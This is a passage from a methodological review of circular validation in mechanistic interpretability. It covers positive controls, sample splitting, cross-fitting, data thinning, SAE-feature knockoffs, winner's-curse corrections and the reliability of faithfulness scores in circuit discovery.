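| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

In the smaller model, 90% of the positive controls passed overall, compared with 40% of the candidates. An insensitive test therefore can't easily explain why most candidates failed there, unless their effects were real but much weaker than those of the gradient directions.

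In layer 8 of the larger model, removing the direction nearly always did less damage before *C* than elsewhere. The test could still detect effects in that layer, because 42% of the candidates passed it. The problem is probably the positive control, since a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and removing a whole direction can be a large one. Either way, a failed candidate in the larger model is harder to interpret, because there is no measure of how often a true effect would pass there.

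The researchers rely on the positive controls only in the smaller model, where fewer than 10% had the opposite effect. But they used the same score to judge whether a control had the opposite effect and whether it passed, so choosing the layers where the controls behaved well also raised the reported detection rate, as they acknowledge. This is a small case of circular validation in a study designed to avoid it, and using separate text for the two judgements would not have removed it.

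### An empty model that passes on new data

*Null Controls* also includes a clear example of why new data can't fix the problem of using the same quantity to find and confirm candidates. Physicists often try to reduce a complicated system to a few variables. They then test the reduced model for "closure", which means that the future values of those variables can be predicted from the variables alone, without going back to the full system.

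A reduced model whose only variable is always zero will always be right when it predicts that the variable will stay at zero. The researchers tried this model on 129 published chaotic systems, fitting it on some trajectories and testing it on others. It passed the test on 124 systems and failed on the other five only because the software had to evaluate the system's equations at a point where they are undefined. A version that avoids this step passed on all 129. The serious candidates, built from each system's slowest-changing directions, did not pass on any system.

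A search that picks models by how well they predict themselves would choose a constant model, and the same check on new trajectories would confirm it every time, because a constant model predicts itself perfectly. But self-prediction doesn't measure how much of the original system the model still describes.

The researchers added a second test of whether the reduced model can be used to reconstruct physical quantities chosen beforehand. The constant model failed this test on all 129 systems. They also built simpler systems for which they knew the right answer. On these, closure alone accepted 47 of 72 empty or misleading models, while the two tests together accepted none of the 72 and all 24 correct models.

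A similar problem arose when the researchers compared language models by fitting a map from one model's activations to another's. They accepted a map if either of two scores exceeded 0.5, but one of those scores, linear CKA, measures how similar the two sets of activations are overall and doesn't use the map. Rotating the map at random ruined its predictions but left linear CKA at 0.61, on held-out text as well. To test the maps by intervention, the researchers altered the first model's activations, used the map to apply the corresponding change to the second model, and checked whether the two models' outputs changed in the same way. The genuine map passed this test in all four pairs of models, while all 20 deliberately broken maps failed.

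### What each stage of a longer pipeline adds

Some pipelines use several filters in a row, and their number matters less than whether each one can overturn the last. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has three steps. The first measures how varied each head's output is across prompts, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the output's total strength that lies along the *i*th direction. A head that produces the same vector for every prompt has a ratio of 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions has a ratio of 20. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across training. The second step keeps heads that attend to the token the task requires, and the third ablates them.

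The first step worked well in the small codeword model, where it picked four of the 128 heads. Removing those four together lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. But when Xu trained the same network from a different random start, the first step picked four different heads. Removing these cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing the original four, none of which it had picked this time, cut accuracy to 25%. The first step had missed heads that mattered just as much, and Xu discovered this only by ablating heads it had not picked.

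In larger models, the first step adds little. The six top-ranked heads in Pythia 410M were mostly unrelated to copying, and removing them cut accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. When Xu applied the second step to all 384 heads, it found 11, and removing those cut accuracy to zero. The first step had ranked only three of the 11 in its top 30. For the billion-parameter models, Xu therefore screens every head by its attention instead of using the first step to choose candidates.

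The ablation step is most informative when it also tests random sets of heads. In OLMo 1B, removing three selected heads cut accuracy from 1.0% to 0.05%, while removing a random set raised it to 2.2%. In OLMoE, removing four selected heads had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 4.8% to zero. But removing a random set from the same layers cut it to 1.3%, so about three-quarters of the drop did not depend on removing the selected heads.

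Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, use three stages to find SAE features that make a model express a given emotion. They first list the 25 tokens whose logits each feature directly raises the most. They then ask a language model to rate how well those tokens fit the emotion. Finally, they steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations while it writes, and ask five language models to name the emotion in the text.

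The second stage examines the same 25 tokens as the first, so it filters the list without providing independent evidence. The third stage, steering, can contradict both. An SAE feature whose top tokens were nearly all forms of "comedy" got a perfect rating, but the steered text mostly conveyed embarrassment. Another, with vague top tokens such as "atmospheric" and "feeling", scored only 7 out of 10 but produced awe in all three trials. Passing the third stage is less informative when an SAE feature's top tokens are obvious emotion words, because steering raises the logits of those words and the judges then read them in the text.

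Steering can also confirm a candidate wrongly. As a control, Presa and de Oliveira steered with a randomly chosen SAE feature, and the judges labelled six of seven texts "confusion" because the added direction had made the text incoherent. An SAE feature counts as confirmed if at least four of seven texts show its emotion and no other emotion appears in two or more, so this one would have passed as a confusion feature. Without the random control, any SAE feature that makes the model's writing incoherent could have entered the catalogue.

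In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested how much steering adds to the usual descriptors, a component's top tokens and the text that activates it. They assembled ten groups of three to five components that looked alike on both descriptors. In each group, suppressing only one of the components changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the components in each group by how likely each was to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 using both descriptors and 0.355 when also told which later components each one influences. The sample is small, and descriptors should do better in general because the researchers chose these components for their similarity. Among close lookalikes, though, the result of steering was almost entirely new information.

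### When a candidate fails

An ablation may fail only because the researcher tested the wrong prompt. In one group of components identified by Anthropic, two were associated with green. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. The second component influences later components that deal with colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this component changed the answer to the code for blue.

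The type of intervention can matter too. In *Null Controls*, the researchers also activated each SAE feature at positions where it was normally silent and checked whether this helped the model predict its token. Of the 222 SAE features that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed this one. Another component may do the same job as a feature and take over when that feature is removed, so that ablation has little effect but activation may still have one. However, the researchers ran no matched controls for the activation test, so some of the 100 may be false passes.

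The more often real candidates pass the filter, the more a failure should lower the researcher's confidence. Suppose half of her candidates are real and 5% of null ones pass. If 90% of the real ones pass, a candidate that fails has about a 10% chance of being real. If only half of them pass, the chance is 34%. She needs positive controls to estimate how often real candidates pass, and without them "not confirmed" is a fairer description of a failed candidate than "refuted".

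The opposite risk is that a researcher keeps changing the filter until a candidate passes. Presa and de Oliveira found that SAE features for craving and envy fell short at their default steering strength and did better at a higher one. The default may well have been too weak, and they now try four strengths for every new candidate. But if a null candidate has a 5% chance of passing at each strength and the four results are independent, it has a 19% chance of passing at least once. In practice the results will be correlated, so the true figure should be lower. The researcher can measure it by testing every matched control at the same four strengths.

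## Using the same quantity again: fresh data and corrected tests

A researcher can't always filter by a different quantity. If she claims that removing certain attention heads raises the loss, she has to measure the rise in loss, which is also the best guide to which heads to examine. If she uses the same data to find and filter the heads, those that scored high by chance can pass the filter for the same reason. She can avoid this by filtering on new data or by using a test that corrects for the selection.

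### How unstable a ranking can be

These remedies matter more when the rankings are noisy. Huang's ranking of heads by ablation effect hardly changed between batches of prompts, so new prompts made little difference. Rankings of SAE features by how well a language model can explain them are far less stable.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied the automated scores behind such rankings. One language model reads texts that activate an SAE feature and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In the "simulation" version, the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

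They scored about 250 SAE features in each experiment. When they switched between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text, the overlap between the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each was only 0.68 times what chance would predict. Two random lists of ten from 250 share 0.4 features on average, so the two top-ten lists would usually have none in common.

Some of this could be real, since an SAE feature may be easier to describe on one kind of text than on another. But for three of the four scores, the top ten also overlapped at around chance level or below when the researchers drew new example texts from the same collection. Rewording the descriptions changed the top ten much less, and for two of the scores almost not at all.

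The problem was hard to see in the average scores. In the smaller model, Pythia 160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four collections of text. However, stable differences between SAE features accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in individual scores. By the regression formula, an SAE feature that scores 0.3 above average on one collection should score less than 0.01 above average on another. A list of "the ten most interpretable SAE features" therefore mostly reflects which texts the researcher used.

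### Splitting the prompts

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher selects components on one set of prompts and tests them on another. This assumes that errors in the two sets are unrelated, which is often false when many prompts come from a few templates.

Suppose she has 1,000 prompts from ten templates, and 10% of the variance in a component's effect comes from the template. If she divides the prompts at random, both halves contain all ten templates. As a share of the total variance, the error in each half's average is

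0.1/10 from templates + 0.9/500 from individual prompts = 0.0118

The template part, 0.01, is the same in both halves, so their errors have a correlation of 0.01/0.0118, or 0.85. More than half of the null components on her shortlist would then pass a 5% cut-off. If she puts five templates in each half instead, the errors are unrelated, but each half's error variance rises to 0.0218 because it averages over only five templates.

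Near-duplicates, such as prompts that differ only in a name, should also stay together when the data is split. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule with 5,789 DNA segments from 1,362 longer regions, keeping all the segments from a region in the same training, validation or test set.

Splitting also leaves less data for the test. An effect that is 3 standard errors from zero on all the prompts is about 2.1 standard errors from zero on half of them, and its chance of exceeding a cut-off of 1.645 falls from 91% to 68%. A researcher who can generate more prompts can make up for this with extra computation. The loss matters more when people had to write or label the data.

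### A worked case: UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses sample splitting to look for shortcuts in text classifiers. Shortcuts are surface patterns that predict a label without being relevant to the task. The candidates are patterns in text rather than components of a network, but the pipeline has the same structure, and both steps use the same quantity. The main dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

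1. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs, such as a check for negation in the second sentence. It proposed 625, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty programs.
2. The researchers run these programs on 5,000 examples, then set aside 30% of the examples for validation.
3. On the other 70%, they test every pattern against every label with Fisher's exact test, which detects associations in a two-by-two table. They correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They also require an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
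4. They repeat the test on the held-out examples with the same minimum odds ratio.
5. They group patterns that tend to occur together, keep the highest-scoring one from each group, and report the top ten.

With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would reach p < 0.05 by chance if no pattern predicted any label. The retest filters out most of these chance results. GPT-4o may have read some of the held-out examples in the first step, but it didn't see their labels, so it couldn't favour patterns that happened to predict them.

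The pipeline reports at most ten patterns, so the fall from 172 to 10 isn't a replication rate. The sizes of the groups behind the ten show that at least 15 patterns passed the retest. It would be more useful to report how many patterns passed discovery and how many of those passed the retest. The procedure can also find nothing. On one part of RewardBench2, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates was significant.

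The final ranking uses odds ratios from the held-out data, which introduces a new selection effect. The top pattern has a word like "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one like "never" or "no" in the second, and its odds ratio for contradiction is 10.01. The published percentages imply that only about six held-out examples contain this pattern, five of them contradictions. A 95% interval for the odds ratio would be roughly 1.2 to 86. The estimate of 10.01 is probably too high, because a high odds ratio helped the pattern reach the top of the list. An unbiased estimate would need a third set of examples.

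Ravuru and Srivastava then tested a different claim, that trained classifiers rely on these patterns. They had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. The top-ranked pattern failed for both classifiers, but with only 27 rewritten examples, the test could easily have missed an effect.

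On two datasets of film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns had a significant effect. The average odds ratio on held-out data from these datasets was about 5, so the patterns did predict the labels. That result replicated, but it wasn't evidence that the classifier depended on those particular words.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both discovery and testing, but never tests components on the prompts used to select them. The researcher splits the prompts into halves A and B, selects components on A and tests them on B, then selects on B and tests on A, and averages the two results. With five parts instead of two, each selection can use 80% of the prompts.

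The average estimates the effect of a specific set of heads only if both halves select the same ones. Otherwise, it describes how well the selection method tends to perform and doesn't confirm either half's list. The two results are not independent replications, because the noise in each half influences which heads she tests on the other.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set protects against selection only if its results don't influence what the researcher tests next. Suppose she tries 100 useless changes to her pipeline, and each moves the held-out score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. She keeps the roughly 50 changes that raise the score, by an average of 0.8 points each, for a total gain of about 40 points. On new prompts, the same 50 changes would add up to zero, give or take 7 points.

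Each decision to keep a change uses a little information about the noise in the held-out prompts, even though she never selects components on them and no single step looks like cheating. She can use one held-out set for development and save another for a single final test, and she should record how many times she consulted each. Some circuit-discovery benchmarks keep a test set private for the same reason.

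### When the components were clustered

As the earlier clustering examples showed, splitting the data does not make it valid to test clusters on the descriptors that formed them. Stable differences between heads reappear on new prompts even if the heads vary continuously and form no distinct clusters. If the researcher tests new heads instead, each one has to be assigned to a cluster using the same descriptor values that the test then compares.

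Gao and colleagues keep all the data and change the test. Their p-value answers a narrower question: if the two clusters had the same true average, how often would the gap be this large among datasets that produce these same clusters? They calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the centres of the two clusters.
2. Slide the clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, leaving everything else unchanged.
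3. Find the distances at which the clustering method would still return the same two clusters.
4. Compare the observed distance with the distances that noise would produce, counting only those found in step 3.

In symbols,

*p* = P(*D* ≥ observed distance, given that *D* is in the set from step 3)

Without the restriction, *D* follows a chi distribution scaled by σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), with one degree of freedom per descriptor. Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the cluster sizes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

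The correction makes a large difference in the earlier example, where splitting 400 noise values at the median gave a *t* of 26. The means of the two halves differ by 1.596, or about 16 standard errors if we know that σ is 1. But the lowest value in the upper half is typically only about 0.006 above the highest value in the lower half, so if we slide the halves together by more than that, some values change sides. The corrected test therefore compares 1.596 only with distances above about 1.590. Noise would exceed 1.596 in about 37% of those cases, which gives a p-value of 0.37.

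In this example, the ordinary test gives a false positive almost every time, while the corrected test does so 5% of the time at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues prove that their test has exactly the stated error rate under its assumptions. Its p-values were also valid in the pure-noise simulations where the ordinary test had failed.

Chen and Witten extend the method to k-means, and Chen and Gao extend it to tests on one descriptor at a time. Pomerants and colleagues clustered protein-model heads and ran an ordinary ANOVA on each descriptor. They could have used Chen and Gao's test instead to compare pairs of clusters on each descriptor.

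These tests assume that the noise is normal and that the researcher knows its variance. In practice she has to estimate the variance, and if she uses the overall spread of the data, any real gap between clusters makes the estimate too large. Gao and colleagues show that an overestimate keeps the false-positive rate under control in large samples, but it makes real differences harder to detect. The correction also covers only the clustering procedure she specifies, so it doesn't account for her trying several numbers of clusters and choosing one by eye.

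She also has to decide what σ represents. If it includes only the noise from prompts, she is testing whether the two groups of heads have different true averages, which is easier to check by measuring the same heads on new prompts. Biologists usually can't measure the same cell again, because sequencing destroys it. If σ also includes how much heads of the same kind differ from one another, she is testing whether there is more than one kind of head, which she can't find out by measuring the same heads on new prompts.

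### Dividing each measurement in two

Data thinning divides every measurement into two independent parts, one for discovery and one for testing. Suppose an SAE feature fires *X* times in a text, and *X* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, as it would if firings occurred independently at a constant rate. The researcher assigns each firing to the discovery part with probability ε and to the test part otherwise. The probability of getting *a* firings in the first part and *b* in the second is

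[e^(−λ) λ^(*a*+*b*) / (*a*+*b*)!] × [(*a*+*b*)! / (*a*! *b*!)] × ε^*a* (1−ε)^*b*

= [e^(−ελ) (ελ)^*a* / *a*!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1−ε)λ)^*b* / *b*!]

The second line is the product of two Poisson probabilities, so the parts are independent, with means ελ and (1−ε)λ. *Thinning, Entropy and the Law of Thin Numbers* (2009) gives the rule that a thinned Poisson count is still Poisson. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends the idea to other distributions, including the normal and the gamma.

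For a normal measurement *X* with known noise variance σ², the researcher draws extra noise *Z* with the same variance and computes

*X*₁ = *X* + τ*Z*  and  *X*₂ = *X* − *Z*/τ

Both parts have the same mean as *X*. Their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0, so they are independent. A larger τ leaves more of the information for testing. This is a form of data fission, a method introduced in *Data fission* (2021). Fission also allows dependent parts, as long as the researcher knows the distribution of the second given the first.

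Neither method creates new information. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) shows that when the parts are independent, the information in them adds up to the information in the original measurement. With τ = 1, each part has twice the original noise variance, the same as if the researcher had used half as many prompts.

The parts are independent only if her noise model is right. If the true variance is *V* but she assumes *v*, an equal split leaves a correlation of (*V* − *v*)/(*V* + *v*) between them. The same formula holds for counts, where the Poisson model assumes the variance equals the mean. SAE features often fire in bursts, as the features that responded to "Townsend" in a single article did, and bursts can raise the variance above the mean. If the variance of a count is three times its mean, the correlation is 0.5, and 24% of the null components on the shortlist pass instead of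 5%.

A single yes-or-no observation also cannot be thinned. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) allows thinning a binomial count only if it comes from more than one trial. A researcher can thin the number of prompts, out of 1,000, on which an SAE feature fired, but this is equivalent to splitting the prompts.

Thinning keeps every component in both parts, so the researcher doesn't have to assign new components to clusters. But to test whether there is more than one kind of head, she needs to know how much heads of one kind vary, which is hard to estimate before she knows which heads belong together. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of these methods, cites "Running in circles", a critique of fission and thinning after clustering.

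### Knockoffs for SAE features

Some methods select and test in a single step, so the data don't need splitting. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used one of these to look for SAE features in the language model Pythia 70M associated with positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 examples from film reviews. Enkhbayar first kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This screening ignored the sentiment labels, so it shouldn't bias the later test.

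The method gives every SAE feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other SAE features but contains no extra information about the labels. If **X** holds the centred activations and Σ is their covariance, the copies are

**X**(*I* − Σ⁻¹*S*) + **U***C*

where **U** is fresh normal noise and *C* scales it so that the copies have the right covariance. The diagonal matrix *S* controls how much the copies differ from the originals. If some SAE features nearly duplicate others, *S* has to be small, so the copies closely resemble the originals and the test loses power.

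Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on the originals and copies together and gave each SAE feature the score

*W* = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

If an SAE feature has no link to sentiment beyond what the others provide, its original and copy are interchangeable, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects SAE features above the smallest threshold *t* that satisfies

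(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

With *q* = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 at a threshold of 0.158. The rule implies that at most 11 had scores of −0.158 or below.

If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. This is an average over repeated experiments, so Enkhbayar goes too far in suggesting that researchers could report at most 10% of these 129 as false. The paper is also wrong to treat the other 383 as necessarily noise, since the method may have missed real associations or found one SAE feature redundant given another.

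The guarantee also requires the copies to match the full joint distribution of the activations. Enkhbayar uses normal copies, but an SAE feature's activation is zero whenever the feature is inactive. The third-highest-scoring feature was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normal copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so it is easy to tell from the original. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but says in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality.

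The mismatch may do little harm, because the classifier probably depends mostly on the averages and covariances, which the copies match. One way to check is to keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a known set of SAE features, and count how many other features the method selects.

Enkhbayar also reports that the average score of the selected SAE features was 5.40 times the average size of the rejected scores, and treats a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful difference. But selecting features by score guarantees a gap. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2, so the ratio of 5.40 is weaker evidence than it appears.

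*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) tests every SAE feature at once instead of using the artificial copies. For example, an economist might ask which of roughly 10,000 SAE features appear more often in survey answers from people who received some information than in answers from people who didn't. The method limits the chance of *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses *k*. It works with present-or-absent values and doesn't need activations to be normally distributed, but its guarantee holds only in large samples. Carlson uses a language model to describe the discoveries and scores the descriptions on held-out text.

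### Correcting the estimate

A researcher may already believe that the top component has an effect and want to know how large it is. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in experiments that compare several treatments, such as versions of a website. They distinguish three quantities:

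- The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true effect.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true effect of the best treatment.
- Regret is how far the winner's true effect falls short of the best one.

The regret is the selective curse minus the global curse. The selective curse is the relevant one for a researcher who reports what a particular head does.

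The winner's curse is larger when the candidates' true effects are closer together. If two heads have equal true effects and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. If one head's true effect is 3 standard errors larger, the bias is only 0.06 standard errors. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gave the least selective bias when the treatments were equal or nearly equal, while the uncorrected estimate did best when the difference was large. They recommend using the uncorrected estimates to choose a winner, however large the difference is, because these use all the data.

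Correction can do harm. It usually makes the estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that an experimenter may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats the existing default. Some methods also produce wider intervals than necessary.

A correction can also shrink estimates too much if it assumes the wrong distribution of effects. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 components were null and 50 had a true effect of 3. The regression formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve, so it treats the 50 large effects as the curve's tail and would shrink an estimate of 4 to about 1.3. But a component with an estimate of 4 has about a 99% chance of being one of the 50, with a true effect of 3. Measuring the selected components on new prompts avoids this assumption.

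### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved if the quantity is a poor measure of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts are easy to generate | Sample splitting, with templates and near-duplicates kept together | A head that raises the loss for an unrelated reason does so again on the new prompts |
| Data are scarce | Cross-fitting | Every part of the data contains the same flaw in the measurement |
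| The pipeline goes through many revisions | A final test set that the researcher uses once | The revisions have tuned the pipeline to the wrong quantity |
| It is impossible to repeat a measurement, but its noise is well understood | Thinning or fission | Both parts inherit any bias in the original measurement |
| The claim is that clusters differ on the descriptors that formed them | Selective inference | Heads with different attention patterns may still do the same job |
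| Thousands of SAE features might be associated with a label | Knockoffs, or testing all of them at once | The model may not use an SAE feature that predicts the label |
| The claim is about the size of the top component's effect | New prompts, or a winner's-curse correction suited to the gap between candidates | An accurate ablation effect doesn't identify the component's function |

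## Auditing a finished result, with circuit discovery as the example

Reviewers can find most circular validation in a finished study by asking five questions, even though it is too late to choose the study's descriptors or hold back prompts. They should be able to answer the first two from the paper and its code. The third requires controls, and the last two require rerunning the pipeline.

| Question | Worrying answer | Possible innocent explanation | Fault it can catch |
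|---|---|---|---|
| What did each stage measure, and on which data? | Two stages used the same quantity, an estimate of it, or the same prompts | The claim is only about that quantity, and the second stage measured it more accurately | Shared quantity, shared data |
| How many candidates entered and left each stage? | Nearly all passed, or the paper counts only the survivors | Discovery worked well and left few null components to reject | A filter that rejects nothing, hidden selection |
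| Could a null component have failed the filter? | Controls pass too, or nobody tested any | The controls have the claimed property after all | Shared quantity |
| Does the result survive rerunning discovery without the suspect descriptor? | The candidates change completely | Only that descriptor could detect them, or the list changes on every run | Shared quantity |
| What does the whole pipeline return on shuffled labels or a randomly initialised model? | Similar components with similar scores | The null inputs still contain some real structure | Shared data, an over-flexible search |

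Circuit discovery is a good test case for these questions because researchers often use patching both to choose a circuit and to evaluate it.

### What each stage measured

To look for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of neurons), and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is part of the input to the other. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers look for a small set of edges that can produce a behaviour without the rest. A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

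To run a circuit alone, researchers usually replace the signal on every edge outside it with the signal from another prompt, such as one with different names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)]

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and the other prompt's answer. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every edge replaced.

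Methods differ in how they choose the edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, and EAP-IG is a more careful version. ACDC removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, combines two of these ideas for GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first ranks the edges, and the top 3,000 stay. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then removes edges from this set to increase

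*w* × (1 − edges kept / 3,000) − *λ* × (shortfall below the target faithfulness)

Khadka set *λ* high, so the policy rarely gains by dropping below the target. The policy produces several circuits for each behaviour, and Khadka keeps the most faithful one and reports its faithfulness. This pipeline therefore uses patching effects four times: in the ranking (as an estimate), in the reward, in the choice of the final circuit, and in the reported result.

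### The dispute over faithfulness

One could object that such a circuit has only passed the test it was built to pass. For comparison, Khadka also ran ACDC at three thresholds on ten behaviours and, for each, kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Nine of the reported scores lie between 0.90 and 0.94, as the selection rule more or less guaranteed. The only informative score is the tenth, for naming the capital of a country, where no threshold gave a score above 0.72.

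Defenders of the practice have two replies. The first is that faithfulness is the property they claim to have shown. If a paper claims only that certain edges are enough to reproduce the model's output when the other edges carry signals from another prompt, then faithfulness is the right thing to measure, and the only extra safeguard needed is testing on new prompts.

The second reply is that scoring a whole circuit differs from scoring its parts. Suppose two edges carry the same information. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so both get low scores, but a circuit that leaves out both will fail. High-scoring edges can therefore make a poor circuit. When Khadka built circuits directly from EAP-IG scores, the circuits for two of the ten behaviours never reached a faithfulness of 0.9, even with all 3,000 edges.

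This second reply is a good defence of EAP and EAP-IG, which score edges one at a time. It is a weak defence of Edge-SP and Khadka's policy, which evaluate whole circuits during the search, and of ACDC, which tests each edge with the rest of the current circuit in place.

The first reply is sound, but many researchers want to make the stronger claim that the model normally produces the behaviour through these edges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why faithfulness can't establish that. Large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, so several incompatible circuits can be faithful at once. Even the smallest faithful circuit isn't always unique.

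### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the more basic question of whether faithfulness picks out the better of two circuits of the same size. Four of their 14 tasks, including IOI, were in pretrained language models and already had published circuits. The other ten were in small models that other researchers had built to contain a known circuit.

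Each circuit got two scores, one for faithfulness and one for held-out behaviour. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another 100 prompts, except on one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, where it was how often the circuit gave a valid answer. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had worse held-out behaviour.

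They first made circuits by swapping random edges in and out of the known ones, so that no discovery method was involved. With resampling, where the replacement signals come from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the four pretrained tasks. They then ran each discovery method 30 times per task, on separate prompts, and compared circuits found by the same method. The results for the pretrained tasks were as follows.

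| Method | Misranked pairs, resampling | Average loss when misranked | Misranked pairs, zeros | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

The loss is the held-out behaviour, in percentage points, that a researcher gives up by choosing the more faithful circuit. The 11.75-point figure covers only the pairs of Edge-SP circuits on the four pretrained tasks that faithfulness misranked when it used zeros as the replacement. Averaged over all Edge-SP pairs, the loss is 0.429 × 11.75, or about 5 points. With resampling, the same calculation gives 0.2 to 0.3 points for every method.

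In the ordinary setting, misranking is common but has little effect. Some of it is probably noise. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a 1-point gap is a difference of three answers out of 300.

The high rates under zeros also need careful interpretation. Measuring held-out behaviour requires patching too, because a circuit can't run without something on the missing edges, and Geng and colleagues always used resampling for this, which fills those edges with signals from other prompts. The right-hand columns therefore compare faithfulness under zeros with behaviour under resampling. They show that the circuits that perform best under zeros are often not the ones that perform best under resampling. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can also match the model's answers without being the mechanism the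 model uses.

The models with known circuits give stronger evidence of a problem. On one of these tasks, with zeros as the replacement, 72% of the altered circuits that were compared with the true circuit had higher faithfulness but worse behaviour, by an average of 61 points. Selecting and reporting circuits by faithfulness under zeros would have favoured those circuits, and testing on new prompts would probably have confirmed the choice.

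Using several versions of faithfulness doesn't remove the circularity. The scores come from the same patched runs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Geng and colleagues scored the discovered circuits with three formulas, based on probabilities, logits and the overall distribution. On the pretrained tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

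Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals disturb the remaining parts of the circuit, and that this affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the missing signals to their normal values. For each pair, they tried up to 50 choices of signals on the first set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the second. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100.

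The second set of prompts was a useful precaution, because restoring only about 5% of the groups of missing signals yielded a correction for 72 pairs on the first set, and only 60 held up on the second. But 50 attempts gave the search a lot of freedom, and the figure of 96 would be easier to interpret beside the number of correct rankings that the same search could reverse. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself.

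These results weaken the first reply in the dispute. Faithfulness scores can rank the same circuits differently depending on whether activations are replaced with zeros or with resampled values, so a researcher who claims that a circuit is faithful has to say which replacement was used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, sensibly reports recovery of the behaviour, overlap between components and the effects of ablation separately, since they need not agree.

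### Which data each stage used

Researchers may say they used held-out prompts without saying how often they looked at them. Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark to limit access to held-out prompts. Each task has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning the method, a public test set, and a private test set that users never see. Users upload their circuits, and the benchmark's operators score them. For IOI, the private set also uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

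Testing on a private set protects against sharing data between discovery and evaluation, tuning a method to the test prompts, and finding circuits that work only for certain names. Repeated submissions could still gradually overfit methods to the private set.

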